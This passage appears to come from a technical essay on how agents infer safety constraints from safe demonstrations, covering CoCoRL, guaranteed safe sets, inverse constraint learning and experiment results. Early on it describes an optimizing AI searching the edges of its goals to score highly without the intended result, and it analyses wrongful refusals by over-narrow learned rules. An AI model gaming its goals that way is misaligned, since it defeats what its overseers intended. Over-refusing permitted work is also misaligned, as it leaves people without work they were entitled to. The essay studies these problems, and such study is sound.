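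Taylor replied that such burritos would be very unnatural, since natural ones contain no nanomachines. Armstrong answered that the examples allow some variation in metal but none in carbon-14, and admitted that he might have chosen a better example. Taylor's doubt seems justified, because tinfoil is very different from nanomachines. Even so, if all the examples share an accidental property that ordinary methods can't reproduce, a system that has to match them may need extraordinary methods.

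One coherent case, even an unlikely one, is enough to refute the claim that a more natural score always means a more ordinary burrito. But it doesn't show how often a real system would face such a choice. The molecular smiles and the simulated sandwich also identify ways to fail, but only experience with actual systems can show how common those failures are.

### Features the system lacks

If all of a learner's examples have high carbon-14 and no botulinum toxin, they can't show that only one of these properties matters. A learner that keeps whatever its examples have in common, as Find-S does, will require both.

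The learner also can't require something it can't represent, just as a card player who sees only suits can't learn the rule "only threes". If the system's features don't distinguish botulinum toxin from other proteins, even its narrowest concept may include poisoned burritos. Adding features excludes more poisons, but also more good burritos. Suppose there are 1,600 irrelevant yes-or-no features, each independent and equally likely to be yes or no. Five burritos will all agree on about 100 of them by chance, and a new burrito has one chance in 2¹⁰⁰ of matching on all 100. With 20 burritos, such coincidences almost disappear. More examples don't help with a property like carbon-14, which all the burritos share for the same reason.

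Armstrong's 2026 *Value generalisation Theory of Change* argues that goals such as "save lives" refer to features of a system's model of the world, and may stop being well defined when the system adopts a new model. An optimizing system will also search for unusual cases at the edges of its goals, where it is most likely to score highly without producing the intended result. Armstrong concludes that caution alone is not enough and that systems must learn to extend human values to new situations.

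In *Value generalisation 2*, Armstrong tested the language model Claude 5 Fable with a version of an old story. Plato is said to have defined a human as a featherless biped, and Diogenes is said to have responded by holding up a plucked chicken. Armstrong described the chicken to the model as a small, pale fellow who was clearly too stupid to be human. The model insisted that the fellow was human and recommended using a chicken for the objection instead, without mentioning that the fellow might be one.

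A commenter objected that onlookers would have seen the bird, while the model had only a few words to go on. The objection is fair, and a single prompt is weak evidence. Armstrong agreed that a system trained to describe scenes could solve this case, but expected it to fail in others, because describing a scene correctly is an unsolved problem. He would value even a system that could only recognize unfamiliar situations and then stop or ask a person.

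*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues, more hopefully, that AI systems plausibly learn concepts such as honesty and harmlessness early in training, which makes these concepts more likely to shape their motivations. Evolution couldn't make humans care directly about genetic fitness in this way, because humans had no concept of it until recently. The essay grants that a system can understand a concept without being motivated by it.

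A model trained on human writing certainly has a concept of poison. It still has to learn that poison matters in a burrito and the level of carbon-14 doesn't. Human writing can teach it that too, but then the model avoids poison because it knows what people want from food, which it could do without a narrow concept of a burrito.

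## Proofs about permissions inferred from safe demonstrations

Suppose an agent learns only from safe demonstrations, which are recorded acts or courses of action that broke no constraint. Each hypothesis is a set of permitted behaviors. If any such set could be the right one, an agent that follows the Subset Principle may do only what it has seen somebody do.

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) gives the example of a grid of 25 squares, any of which might be forbidden. There are about 34 million possible sets of forbidden squares. Four safe demonstrations cross 17 of the squares, which leaves eight unknown and reduces the possible sets to 256. A cautious agent can then move only on those 17 squares. To go anywhere else, it needs an assumption about what constraints are like or about how the demonstrators chose their paths.

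### Mixing safe policies

People who drive different routes in different styles still obey the same traffic rules. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) present CoCoRL, a method for an agent that knows neither the demonstrators' goals nor the limits they share. They model the problem as a constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent's current state and action determine the probability of each next state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. Every action has one or more costs, and a policy is safe if the expected total of each cost stays within a threshold. In these totals, a cost *t* steps ahead has a weight of γᵗ, where γ is a fixed number below 1, so later costs count for less.

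The agent doesn't know the costs, but it knows a list of features, which are measurable properties of states and actions. It assumes that each cost is a weighted sum of these features with unknown weights. Whether a policy π is safe then depends only on its expected feature totals, f(π).

Take two safe policies, and let the agent choose between them at random before it starts, following the first with probability λ. Its expected feature totals are λf(π₁) + (1 − λ)f(π₂). For a cost with weights φ and threshold ξ,

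φ·[λf(π₁) + (1 − λ)f(π₂)] = λ φ·f(π₁) + (1 − λ) φ·f(π₂) ≤ ξ,

because φ·f(π₁) and φ·f(π₂) are each at most ξ. The same holds for every cost, so the mixture is safe. The feature totals of safe policies therefore form a convex set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. CoCoRL permits every policy whose totals are a weighted average of the demonstrators' totals. These averages make up the convex hull of the demonstrations, the smallest convex set that contains them. (Convex sets are closed under intersection, so the hull is the only most specific generalization.) The demonstrators have to be safe, but they needn't be good at what they are doing.

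Suppose a cleaning robot has two features, the shares of its time that it spends in room A and in room B. It spends the rest in its dock. If two safe demonstrations have shares of (0.2, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.2), the hull is the line segment between these points. The robot may then use shares of (0.4, 0.4), which nobody demonstrated, but not (0.1, 0.1).

Refusing (0.1, 0.1) is a mistake if the true rule is that the robot may spend at most 0.9 of its time in the rooms, perhaps because of the noise. But the same demonstrations also fit a rule that the robot must spend at least 0.8 of its time there to get the rooms clean, and this rule forbids (0.1, 0.1). Lindner and colleagues prove that no set larger than the hull is safe in every case, because the true limits might coincide exactly with the hull's edges. This is possible even if each demonstrator did as well as possible by their own goals, since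 someone who doesn't care where the robot goes is satisfied with any safe policy.

With an extra assumption, the agent can permit (0.1, 0.1). If it assumes that spending less time in a room is never forbidden, it can permit every point at or below some point of the segment in both features, including (0.1, 0.1) and (0.6, 0). A weaker assumption, that the robot may always stay in its dock, adds the point (0, 0) and turns the segment into a triangle, which contains (0.1, 0.1) but not (0.6, 0).

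The guarantee concerns expected totals, so a single run can exceed the limit. Suppose the robot stays in its dock one day in five and cleans nonstop on the other days, spending half the time in each room. Its average is (0.4, 0.4), which is in the hull, yet it exceeds the noise limit on four days out of five. For a harm that must never happen, the threshold has to be zero. Costs can't be negative, so an expected total of zero means there is no chance of harm.

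The choice of features matters just as much. A car can pass a parked lorry on the left or on the right. Suppose the only feature is the car's average position in the lane, with −1 for the left, 0 for the middle and +1 for the right. An equal mixture of left and right passes then averages 0, and so does driving straight into the lorry. The proof doesn't cover this case, because no weighting of that feature gives the cost of a collision. A second feature that records collisions would distinguish the mixture from driving into the lorry.

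With finitely many states and actions, the agent can avoid such gaps by using a separate feature for every action in every state, because any cost is then a weighted sum of features. But a mixture of demonstrations never includes an action in a state where no demonstrator took it, so the agent is again close to repeating the demonstrations exactly.

Another approach, inverse reinforcement learning, is to infer what the demonstrators were trying to achieve and then pursue it. Lindner and colleagues show that this can produce forbidden behavior even from a perfect demonstration. Suppose the robot has no dock and may spend at most half its time in each room. The only safe policy divides its time equally. Any goal that makes this policy optimal must value the two rooms equally, so staying in room A all day achieves the goal just as well.

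### How many demonstrations the agent needs

CoCoRL is safe with a single demonstration, but then the hull is a single point. To do well at new tasks, the agent needs a hull large enough to contain the best safe policy for each of them.

Under the noise limit, the robot's true safe set is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9). Somebody who cares only about room A will demonstrate (0.9, 0), and somebody who cares only about room B will demonstrate (0, 0.9). Somebody who wants the robot out of the way will leave it in the dock, at (0, 0). The hull of these three demonstrations is the whole safe set.

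Lindner and colleagues generalize this under strong assumptions. Goals are weighted sums of the same features, every demonstrator is exactly optimal, and the agent's future goals come from the same distribution as the demonstrators' goals. Some corner of the safe set is then optimal for each goal, and the agent can fall short only if it hasn't seen that corner. If the safe set has N corners, the probability of falling short on a new goal is at most δ once the number of demonstrations reaches

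k ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − δ/N).

For ten corners and δ = 0.1, this is log 0.01 / log 0.99, or about 458.2, so 459 demonstrations are enough.

The bound is much looser than it needs to be. If a fraction p of goals leads to a particular corner, the chance that k demonstrations miss it and the next goal requires it is p(1 − p)ᵏ. For any p, this is at most about 1/(2.7k). Adding this limit over ten corners shows that 37 demonstrations suffice. But the number of corners grows quickly. A safe set with ten features and 20 flat sides can have 4,004, and then even the tighter calculation requires about 14,700 demonstrations.

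So far the agent has known each demonstrator's expected totals exactly. In practice it has to average over recordings, and Lindner and colleagues calculate how many it needs from each demonstrator so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no cost exceeds its threshold by more than ε. For d features, n costs and k demonstrators, they give d log(nk/δ) / (2ε²(1 − γ)). Their proof appears to contain a slip. It relies on McDiarmid's inequality, which requires squaring the most that one recording can change the average, and the square is missing. If each cost is between 0 and 1 at every step, the same argument gives

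log(nk/δ) / (2ε²(1 − γ)²).

With 20 demonstrators, three costs, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.5 (5% of the largest possible total), the corrected formula requires about 1,420 recordings from each demonstrator. The published formula requires 284 for two features.

Few people will supply 1,420 recordings of themselves doing the same thing. The agent can instead shrink the hull to the part that is safe for all true totals within the margins of error, but this may leave nothing if there are few recordings. Alternatively, it can assume that each individual recording stayed within the limits, and treat each one as a demonstration with known totals.

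### One unsafe demonstration

Suppose someone once let the robot clean without a break, with shares of (0.3, 0.7), and the recording ended up among the safe ones. The shares total 1.0, above the limit of 0.9. Together with the two earlier demonstrations, this recording makes the hull a triangle. Mixtures that give it more than half the weight exceed the limit, and they make up a quarter of the triangle's area. As with the driving system's boxes, later demonstrations can't remove these mixtures from the hull. Lindner and colleagues list the assumption that demonstrations are safe as one of their method's main limitations.

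Collecting more demonstrations makes the agent more useful but also makes this kind of error more likely. If 1% of recordings are unsafe, a set of 459 has a 99% chance of including at least one that is unsafe. Turner's idea of waiting for similar examples before accepting one would help, but it would also exclude demonstrations at rarely visited corners, the ones that enlarge the hull most.

### What every consistent constraint permits

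Safe sets are often not convex. The floor around a pillar is safe, but a straight line between two points on it may pass through the pillar. For such cases, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2019), in *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, define a guaranteed safe set. Let F contain every constraint in the class that fits the data, and let S(θ) be what constraint θ permits. The guaranteed safe set is

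G = ⋂ { S(θ) : θ ∈ F }.

This is the intersection of all the consistent hypotheses again, so if the true constraint is in the class, it permits everything in G.

A wall has ten gates in a row, and the forbidden gates form one unbroken run. A person standing in front of gate 5 wants to reach the spot directly behind it, and crosses at gate 7. If the agent knows only that this crossing was safe, G contains only gate 7, since any other gate might be forbidden.

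Chou and colleagues therefore add the assumption that demonstrators minimize a known objective, here the distance walked. Routes through gates 4, 5 and 6 would all have been shorter, so those gates must be forbidden. An unbroken run of forbidden gates that includes them can't continue past gate 7, which is permitted. Gates 8, 9 and 10 therefore belong to G, although nobody has used them. The agent remains unsure about gates 1, 2 and 3.

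To classify a gate, the agent can search for a constraint that fits everything and forbids the gate, then for one that fits everything and permits it. If the first search fails, the gate is safe. If the second fails, the gate is forbidden. If both succeed, the agent doesn't know whether the gate is safe.

If the forbidden gates may form two separate runs, gates 8 to 10 drop out of G, because the second run could be there. Chou and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds if the agent allows for at least as many simple shapes as the true constraint needs, and can fail if it allows for fewer. The agent can't infer from the demonstrations how many shapes are enough, since part of the constraint may never have affected them. Someone has to know a sufficient number beforehand, and allowing for more shapes makes G smaller.

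On the grid of 25 squares, assuming that people take the shortest permitted path reduces the 256 possible sets of forbidden squares to three. Only two squares remain uncertain, and at least one of them is forbidden. No journey has a shorter path that crosses just one of them, so the paths people avoid can't show which are forbidden. Large forbidden regions leave more uncertainty. Every path into such a region first crosses its edge, so forbidding only the edge explains why people stay out just as well as forbidding the whole region. The agent can learn about the interior only by assuming that the region has a certain shape, such as a box.

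#### Too small to plan in

An agent that has seen safe demonstrations in two rooms, but none that pass through the door between them, may be unable to get from one room to the other. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) warns that the guaranteed safe set can be tiny or disconnected. Its example is a robot arm in a cluttered home. Unless the demonstrations reveal all of the many constraints there, the robot can't guarantee that any new movement is safe.

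They propose that the agent instead assign probabilities to the constraints that fit the data, plan a path that is safe with a chosen probability, and update the probabilities as it encounters constraints on the way. If the three remaining possibilities on the grid are equally likely, each uncertain square is forbidden in two of the three cases, so a path through one of them has a one in three chance of being safe. An agent that accepts a 5% risk would avoid it. This method lets the agent act where G would leave it stuck, but the safety of its plans depends on the probabilities it started with, because it will plan as if a constraint weren't there if it assigns that constraint a very low probability.

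### Permitting first and forbidding later

An agent can also start from the opposite default, permitting everything except what it must forbid to explain the demonstrations. Scobee and Sastry (2019) developed this approach in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for demonstrators whose goal the agent knows. According to *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), their method starts with no constraints and repeatedly adds the one that most increases the probability of the demonstrations.

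The demonstrators in this model choose imperfectly among the permitted paths, taking each with probability proportional to e raised to the power of its reward. Suppose a shortcut takes 10 minutes, the main road 12 and a scenic road 15, and each minute reduces the reward by half a point. The agent sees ten trips, all on the main road.

| Forbidden roads | Chance of the main road on one trip | Chance of it on all ten trips |
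|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | about 1 in 900,000 |
| The shortcut | 82% | 13% |
| The shortcut and the scenic road | 100% | 100% |

Forbidding the shortcut makes the ten trips about 120,000 times as probable. Also forbidding the scenic road multiplies their probability by only another 7.5, because few drivers would have chosen that road anyway.

Probability alone would still favor forbidding both the shortcut and the scenic road. In this model, forbidding anything that no demonstrator did can only make the demonstrations more probable, so an agent that only maximizes their probability will forbid all of it, as the Subset Principle would. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a version of the objective that subtracts a penalty for each constraint. Forbidding the shortcut raises the logarithm of the probability by 11.7, and forbidding the scenic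 road as well raises it by another 2.0. With a penalty of 5 per constraint, the agent forbids the shortcut and permits the scenic road.

If the scenic road is open, this answer is better than the narrow one. But suppose another road takes 40 minutes, runs through a quarry, and is closed because of blasting. Hardly anyone would choose it even if it were open, so the demonstrators' failure to use it is no evidence that it is closed, however many trips they make. The agent permits it, which does no harm until somebody asks for a delivery beside the quarry. An agent that followed the Subset Principle would have refused both roads. Permitting by default is therefore most dangerous where the agent's tasks differ from the demonstrators', because the demonstrators had no reason to go near the constraints the agent will meet.

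*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) proposes a less strict version of the narrow default. The agent assigns high values to demonstrated actions and lower expected values to undemonstrated ones. It can still choose an undemonstrated action if it reaches a state that no demonstrator visited and has to get back to safety.

### What an avoided shortcut proves

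If a driver wants only to save time and still avoids a faster road, that road must be forbidden. Its absence from her trips therefore serves as a negative example. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) state this inference exactly and prove it in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*.

Compare the next H steps of a demonstration with H alternative steps from the same state. Looking only at the reward within those steps would be misleading, because a quick turn may lead into a traffic jam. Each alternative therefore gets the score

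J = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r₍H−1₎ + γᴴV*(x),

where the r's are the rewards at each step, x is the state the steps lead to, and V*(x) is the most reward that any permitted course of action can still earn from x in the remaining time. If no permitted course exists from x, V*(x) is minus infinity. The lemma says that if the alternative has a higher score than the demonstrated steps, at least one of the alternative steps breaks the constraint.

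The proof assumes that the whole demonstration earns the highest score possible without breaking the constraint. The steps after the point of comparison must then also earn the highest score permitted from that point. Otherwise, the driver could have kept the first part of her trip, switched to a better permitted course and scored higher overall.

Now suppose all H alternative steps are permitted. If no permitted course continues from the state they lead to, their score is minus infinity and can't exceed that of the demonstrated steps. If a permitted course does continue from there, taking the alternative steps and continuing in the best permitted way is itself a permitted course, and it earns exactly J. So J can't exceed the score of the demonstrated steps. An alternative with a higher score must therefore include a forbidden step.

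To use the lemma, the agent has to know the driver's reward, how the car responds to each action, and V*. But V* depends on the constraint that the agent is trying to learn, so Zhang and colleagues estimate it from the rewards that demonstrators went on to earn. They also use the demonstrations to learn how the system responds to actions. If the agent overestimates how well an alternative would turn out, it will treat permitted steps as forbidden. The lemma also shows only that at least one of the alternative's steps is forbidden, while their training method raises the average constraint value over all of them, including any harmless ones. They don't expect the lemma's conditions to hold exactly and use its result as a rough guide for selecting training data.

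Sometimes the agent can draw such conclusions without knowing the goal. Suppose the two people who demonstrated the cleaning robot each acted optimally for a goal that is a weighted sum of the two features, and each strictly preferred their own policy to the other's. The person who demonstrated (0.2, 0.6) prefers it to (0.6, 0.2), so they would like (0.1, 0.7), which is further in the same direction, even more. Since they didn't choose it, Lindner and colleagues' argument implies that (0.1, 0.7) is forbidden. But the noise limit permits it, because the total is only 0.8. If that limit is the true rule, at least one of the assumptions about the demonstrators is false.

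#### When the driver acts from habit

A driver who takes the main road out of habit isn't following the best permitted route, so the proof can't establish whether a faster route is forbidden. An agent that still believes she is optimal will conclude that the shortcut is forbidden. This error seems harmless because it adds only two minutes to each of the agent's trips.

But a false prohibition can also lead to a false permission. Suppose the person who crossed at gate 7 always crosses there, and the only forbidden gate is 9. The agent infers that gates 4, 5 and 6 are forbidden. Because it assumes the forbidden gates are consecutive, it then places gate 9 in the guaranteed safe set.

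The agent might discover its mistake if somebody else crosses safely at gate 5, since no constraint would then fit both the crossing and the inferred prohibition. If nobody ever uses gate 5, the agent gets no warning. For demonstrators who are not quite optimal, Chou and colleagues suggest choosing a constraint that accounts for as many of the inferred violations as possible. The method can then continue, but without its original guarantee.

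It is safer to allow for imperfect demonstrators from the start. If drivers come within 10% of the shortest possible time and the main road takes 12 minutes, the best permitted route takes at least 12/1.1, or about 10.9 minutes. A 10-minute shortcut must therefore be forbidden, but an 11-minute one may be open. With an allowance of 20%, the agent can't conclude anything about the 10-minute shortcut either. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses a similar allowance to infer goals, keeping every reward function under which each demonstrator falls short of the best by no more than a stated amount. Someone has to supply that amount, because it can't be inferred from safe trips on the main road, which look the same whether the shortcut is closed or the driver has never tried it.

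*Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) assumes only that no small change to a demonstration would be both permitted and better. The agent may also be uncertain about what exactly the demonstrator was minimizing. If a path bends where a straighter one would be shorter, it must be touching a constraint at the bend. A driver who takes the main road from habit but drives it efficiently satisfies this weaker assumption. The agent can learn from her trips which corners of the main road she couldn't cut, but they give it no reason to think the shortcut is closed.

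## Experiments with demonstrations, access logs and trained models

A driver's trips may not reveal whether a shortcut is closed, but in a simulator researchers choose the true constraint themselves. They hide it from the learner and then count the agent's mistakes, including both the forbidden things it does and the permitted things it refuses or tasks it leaves undone. They need both counts because either one alone is easy to bring to zero. For example, a car that stays parked never breaks a speed limit.

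### Mixed policies in grids and at a junction

CoCoRL permits any policy whose expected feature totals are a weighted average of the demonstrators' totals. Lindner and colleagues tested it on 10-by-10 grids with 20 goal cells that gave a reward and 10 cells with a limit on how often the agent could visit them. Over 100 runs with randomly placed cells, CoCoRL consistently stayed within the limits, and its reward approached that of the best safe policy as the number of demonstrations grew. Three versions of inverse reinforcement learning broke the limits, including one that was given each demonstrator's goal.

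Lindner and colleagues also tested a copier, which stores the demonstrated policies perfectly and picks the best one for each new task. As long as the grid didn't change, the copier did exactly as well as CoCoRL, even with new goals. The mixtures that CoCoRL adds did not improve its performance on these tasks because, when the reward is a weighted sum of the features, some corner of the hull always has the highest reward, and every corner is a demonstrated policy.

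CoCoRL's advantage appeared when the environment changed. In the training grids one move in five was random, but in the test grids every move worked as intended, and the copied policies became unsafe. Suppose a policy tries to enter a limited cell ten times and the limit is nine visits. With the random moves it gets in between eight and nine times on average, but without them it gets in all ten times. Copying keeps the same policy even though its visit totals change with the environment. CoCoRL instead looks for a new policy that stays within the original totals.

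The second test was a simulated four-way junction with other traffic, where CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to get a high reward. When the hull was small, the search sometimes found no policy inside it, and the car used a default controller that stopped before the junction and got no reward. Every policy the search did find in the hull was safe, so CoCoRL's only errors were unnecessary stops. Inverse reinforcement learning got decent rewards but broke speed limits and followed other cars too closely. It usually avoided crashes, since crashing also reduced its reward.

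The researchers then demonstrated only left and right turns and asked for a car that drives straight on. CoCoRL did this safely, while the copying method had no suitable policy to copy. When aggressive drivers replaced defensive ones, the copied policies again became unsafe, but CoCoRL's stayed safe. CoCoRL also relied on a fact that didn't come from the demonstrations, since Lindner and colleagues knew that standing still was safe in their simulator.

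### Rules made of boxes

A hull in many dimensions is hard for a person to check. Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, instead learned rules that people can read. Their tree splits one feature at a time into intervals where the demonstrations are dense. These intervals form boxes around the data, and the rules forbid everything outside them.

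They justify this with CoCoRL's argument about convex sets, wrongly assuming that joining convex boxes gives another convex set. Their own worked example joins two rectangles into an L, and a straight line between the two ends of an L passes outside it. The boxes also apply to each moment, whereas CoCoRL's theorem is about totals over time. The method therefore has no proof of safety, and only experiments support it.

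In the experiments, two simulated robots, Point and Car, had to reach a goal or push a box to it while avoiding hazards. Baert and colleagues learned rules from one robot and task and applied them to another. The cost in the table measures how much the robot violated the true constraints.

| Rules learned from | Rules applied to | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, reaching a goal | The same | 13.9 | 27.9 |
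| Point, pushing a box | Point, reaching a goal | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Car, reaching a goal | Point, reaching a goal | 12.2 | 41.0 |
| Point, pushing a box | The same | 0.6 | 26.2 |
| Point, reaching a goal | Point, pushing a box | 0.6 | 54.5 |

Rules learned from pushing were too narrow for reaching a goal. They cut violations by 84% but also removed 96% of the reward. Rules learned from reaching a goal were too wide for pushing, and violations doubled without any gain in reward. Rules could also transfer poorly between robots. Those learned from the Point robot's goal task reduced the Car robot's reward on the same task by two-thirds.

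Even without transfer, the cost was well above zero. The demonstrations came from an agent trained with the true constraints, and the learned rules led to about the same cost as that agent's. Some of the supposedly safe demonstrations were therefore almost certainly unsafe.

Baert and colleagues shorten the rules by deleting those that a reward-seeking agent rarely breaks during training. This makes sense for the current task, which such rules hardly affect. But it can delete a real constraint that matters only for the next task, such as the closure of the quarry road that no driver had a reason to use.

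The method also learned from recordings of real drivers on German motorways. Its agents crashed and left the road less often than agents trained without constraints or with a hand-designed reward. Nobody has a complete list of the true constraints, so the researchers couldn't count wrongful refusals, but some are apparent in the rules it learned. One rule forbids speeds below 20.67 metres per second, about 74 kilometres an hour, so a car that obeyed it couldn't brake for a traffic jam. Another pushes the car into the left lane when that lane is empty far ahead and behind, which Baert and colleagues doubt is desirable.

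These rules come from keeping everything the examples have in common. They also show that a narrow hypothesis can be dangerous when obeying it means continuing an action.

### Learning from safe data alone

According to Zhang and colleagues, programs that learn constraints from safe demonstrations alone usually need information about how the system moves and what form the constraint takes. Programs without this information usually try out actions in the environment, where they may break the constraints, or also learn from recordings that may contain violations. In October 2026 Zhang and colleagues reported tests of a method whose constraint learner uses only safe recordings and needs neither kind of information. It generates small changes to the demonstrated actions and treats a change as evidence of a constraint if the demonstrator would have gained from it. The main method they compared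 it with, ICSDICE, learned from the same demonstrations plus a set of worse ones that could include violations.

In four simulated mazes, each method gave every position a risk score, and the researchers marked the riskiest 15% as unsafe. They then measured the overlap between the marked region and the true unsafe region (the area both share divided by the area at least one covers). The overlap averaged 0.707 for the new method and 0.425 for ICSDICE. If the two regions are the same size, an overlap of 0.707 means the method misses about 17% of the unsafe region and wrongly marks an equal area elsewhere. At 0.425, it misses about 40%. Since 15% of each maze is marked for every method, this test measures how well a method locates the unsafe region, but not how well it estimates the region's size.

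A planner then used each learned map to find routes. With the new method's maps, the agent spent between 4% and 9% of its time in forbidden areas, compared with 14% to 21% for ICSDICE. Even with the true map, it spent up to 6% of its time there, because the controller that followed the planned routes cut across corners. The new method improved safety with little loss in performance. In the maze called Wide, the agent reached the goal from an average of 17.7 of 20 starting points, compared with 18.3 for ICSDICE, and in Zigzag from 18.7, compared with 17.3. In Obstacle, its total reward was −55.6, close to the −58.2 it received with the true map. IQ-Learn, an imitation method, would have looked better on violations alone, because it had almost none in Wide, but it reached the goal there from only five starting points.

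Five harder tasks used simulated walking and running robots. For these, the table also gives a lower bound on wrongful refusals, calculated from the shares of steps in a test dataset that the true and learned constraints permit. For the hopping robot, the true constraint permits 45.3% of the steps and the learned one only 24.1%. Even if the true constraint also permits every step in that 24.1%, the learned one wrongly refuses 47% of the steps that the true one permits.

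| Forbidden behavior | Violations per 1,000 steps, ICSDICE | Violations per 1,000 steps, new method | Permitted steps refused by the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot moves too fast | 87.5 | 2.8 | at least 12% |
| Four-legged robot turns its joints too fast | 82.3 | 15.3 | at least 16% |
| Hopping robot bends its foot too far | 110.6 | 17.6 | at least 47% |
| Running robot goes too far back | 83.0 | 54.3 | at least 30% |
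| Two-legged robot walks too fast | 170.1 | 74.3 | at least 22% |

Violations fell by between 34.6% and 96.8%. Average reward rose on the two tasks that limit joints and feet, and fell on the other three.

The learned constraint permits fewer steps than the true one on every task, but some of the steps it permits are unsafe. For the hopping robot, it gives a random forbidden step a higher risk score than a random permitted step only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the running robot the figure is 99%, yet that robot's violations fell the least. An accurate constraint is evidently not enough, because a second program still has to train a robot to obey it. On these five tasks, that second program did use the dataset with possible violations, after removing the steps that the learned constraint forbade.

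Zhang and colleagues also found that, across the five tasks, between 92% and 100% of the invented alternatives they selected contained at least one forbidden state and so broke the constraint. But for the hopping robot, a quarter of the states in these alternatives were harmless, and training raises the risk scores of those too. This may be one reason the learned constraint rules out so many of that robot's permitted steps.

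The method needs both the alternatives and the demonstrations. When Zhang and colleagues trained a constraint only on the alternatives, it ruled out every step in the test dataset on all five tasks. When they used only the conditions that an optimal demonstration must satisfy, the constraint was too permissive on four of the five. For the robot with a speed limit, it allowed 99% of the steps, while the true constraint allows 77%.

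The problem is much easier when the shape of the constraint is given. In a separate test, the learner was given the rule that the robot must not go back beyond some position, and had to estimate only that position, which was −3. From a single demonstration, it estimated −2.98 for the running robot, which is slightly too strict, and −2.05 for the four-legged one, which is moderately too strict. ICSDICE estimated −3.99 for the four-legged robot, which wrongly permits positions between −3.99 and −3.

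The method also depends on knowing what the demonstrators wanted. Zhang and colleagues repeated the five tasks with a reward function that a network had to learn. Even with the better of the two networks they tried, violations by the robot with the joint limit rose from 15.3 to 67.0 per 1,000 steps.

### When refusing isn't safe

Refusal is not always a safe default. With the constraint that refused every step, the running robot hardly moved and broke no rule, but the four-legged robot with the joint limit committed 163 violations per 1,000 steps, more than ten times as many as with the full method. The training program had discarded every step that the constraint refused, so the robot had learned nothing about how to behave but still had to act.

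Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, tested a filter that changes another controller's proposed actions as little as possible to keep the system within a set of safe states. Learning that set requires safe demonstrations, an exact model of how the system moves, and the controller that the demonstrators would have followed if nothing had been in the way. The method treats states as unsafe if this controller would visit them but the demonstrators avoided them.

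One competing method, ROCBF, treats the states at the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe, rather than using the controller to find unsafe states. This is close to the narrowest reading of the data. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision and the percentage that reached the goal.

| System | ROCBF: collision, goal | Yang and Sibai: collision, goal | Trained with true labels: collision, goal |
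|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot that can stop | 0, 9.8 | 0, 80.6 | 0, 86.2 |
| Car at a fixed speed | 69.3, 6.4 | 1.8, 97.6 | 0.3, 99.6 |
| Quadrotor that starts tilted | 75.0, 0 | 17.1, 77.2 | 1.5, 98.0 |

ROCBF was safe but nearly useless for the point robot, and neither safe nor useful for the car and the quadrotor. This is probably because the point robot can always stop, while the car moves at a fixed speed and the quadrotor falls without thrust. Keeping systems like the car and the quadrotor safe requires knowing which states make a later collision unavoidable, and the edge of the demonstrated region doesn't show this. The fourth system, an inverted pendulum, was easier, and ROCBF failed in only 5% of runs.

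With Yang and Sibai's filter, the quadrotor still crashed in about one run in six, compared with one in 67 with a filter trained on true labels. The point robot also learned to treat regions far from the obstacle as forbidden, because all the demonstrations passed close to it.

Another response to this problem is to give the agent the means to recover, as the SafeQIL algorithm does in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*. The training data included 40 demonstrations per task from people who steered simulated robots with a keyboard. The agent also practised in the simulator, so it could break the constraints while it learned. The trained agent was then compared with the people and with an agent that ignored the constraints.

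| Task | People: reward, cost | SafeQIL: reward, cost | No constraints: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 11.4, 0 | 5.3, 34.2 | 27.5, 49.2 |
| Circle inside a boundary | 24.3, 0 | 27.1, 29.3 | 58.8, 392.2 |
| Press buttons | 14.1, 0 | −3.8, 70.1 | 19.5, 299.3 |
| Push a box | 7.5, 0 | −0.6, 57.2 | 1.5, 245.4 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost from constraint violations by 30% to 93% across the four tasks. But people had completed all four without any violations, and they earned more reward than SafeQIL on three. On the button and box tasks, the agent made both kinds of error, violating constraints and earning negative reward.

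Inverse constrained reinforcement learning, a rival method in the same tests, looks for the smallest set of constraints that explains the demonstrations. On the first task, its best version had a cost of 62.6, while the algorithm it builds on had a cost of 61.0 with no constraints. The method had therefore learned nothing useful about safety from the 40 demonstrations.

The results may make several of these methods look better than they are. SafeQIL's designers tuned its settings, and those of the methods they compared it with, to improve the balance between reward and violations. Yang and Sibai's filter depends heavily on a threshold for calling a state unsafe, which they set separately for each system and recommend choosing by trial on validation data. Baert and colleagues picked the best tree depth for each task, and deeper trees make stricter rules. Somebody with only safe demonstrations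 couldn't make these choices in the same way, because measuring violations requires knowing what is forbidden. Negative examples can therefore affect how strict the learner is even when its training data contains none.

### What certainty costs

In a simulated maze, Chou and colleagues measured how much extra control effort an agent needs to stay inside the guaranteed safe set. Five demonstrations were enough to show that there were five obstacles but gave little information about their size, leaving 30 parameters unknown. A quadrotor that avoided everywhere an obstacle might be used 6.29 units of control effort. Another, which weighed how likely obstacles were to be in its way and detected them with a two-metre sensor, used 1.28 on average. A third planned optimistically and used 5.51, because it often explored a likely dead end.

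The second quadrotor did so much better partly because it gathered new evidence as it flew and planned so that it could always avoid a collision if its sensor detected an obstacle. The most cautious policy is therefore often more restrictive than necessary for constraints that a sensor can detect before the agent breaks them. But an agent gets no such warning before it breaks a rule against opening somebody's medical file.

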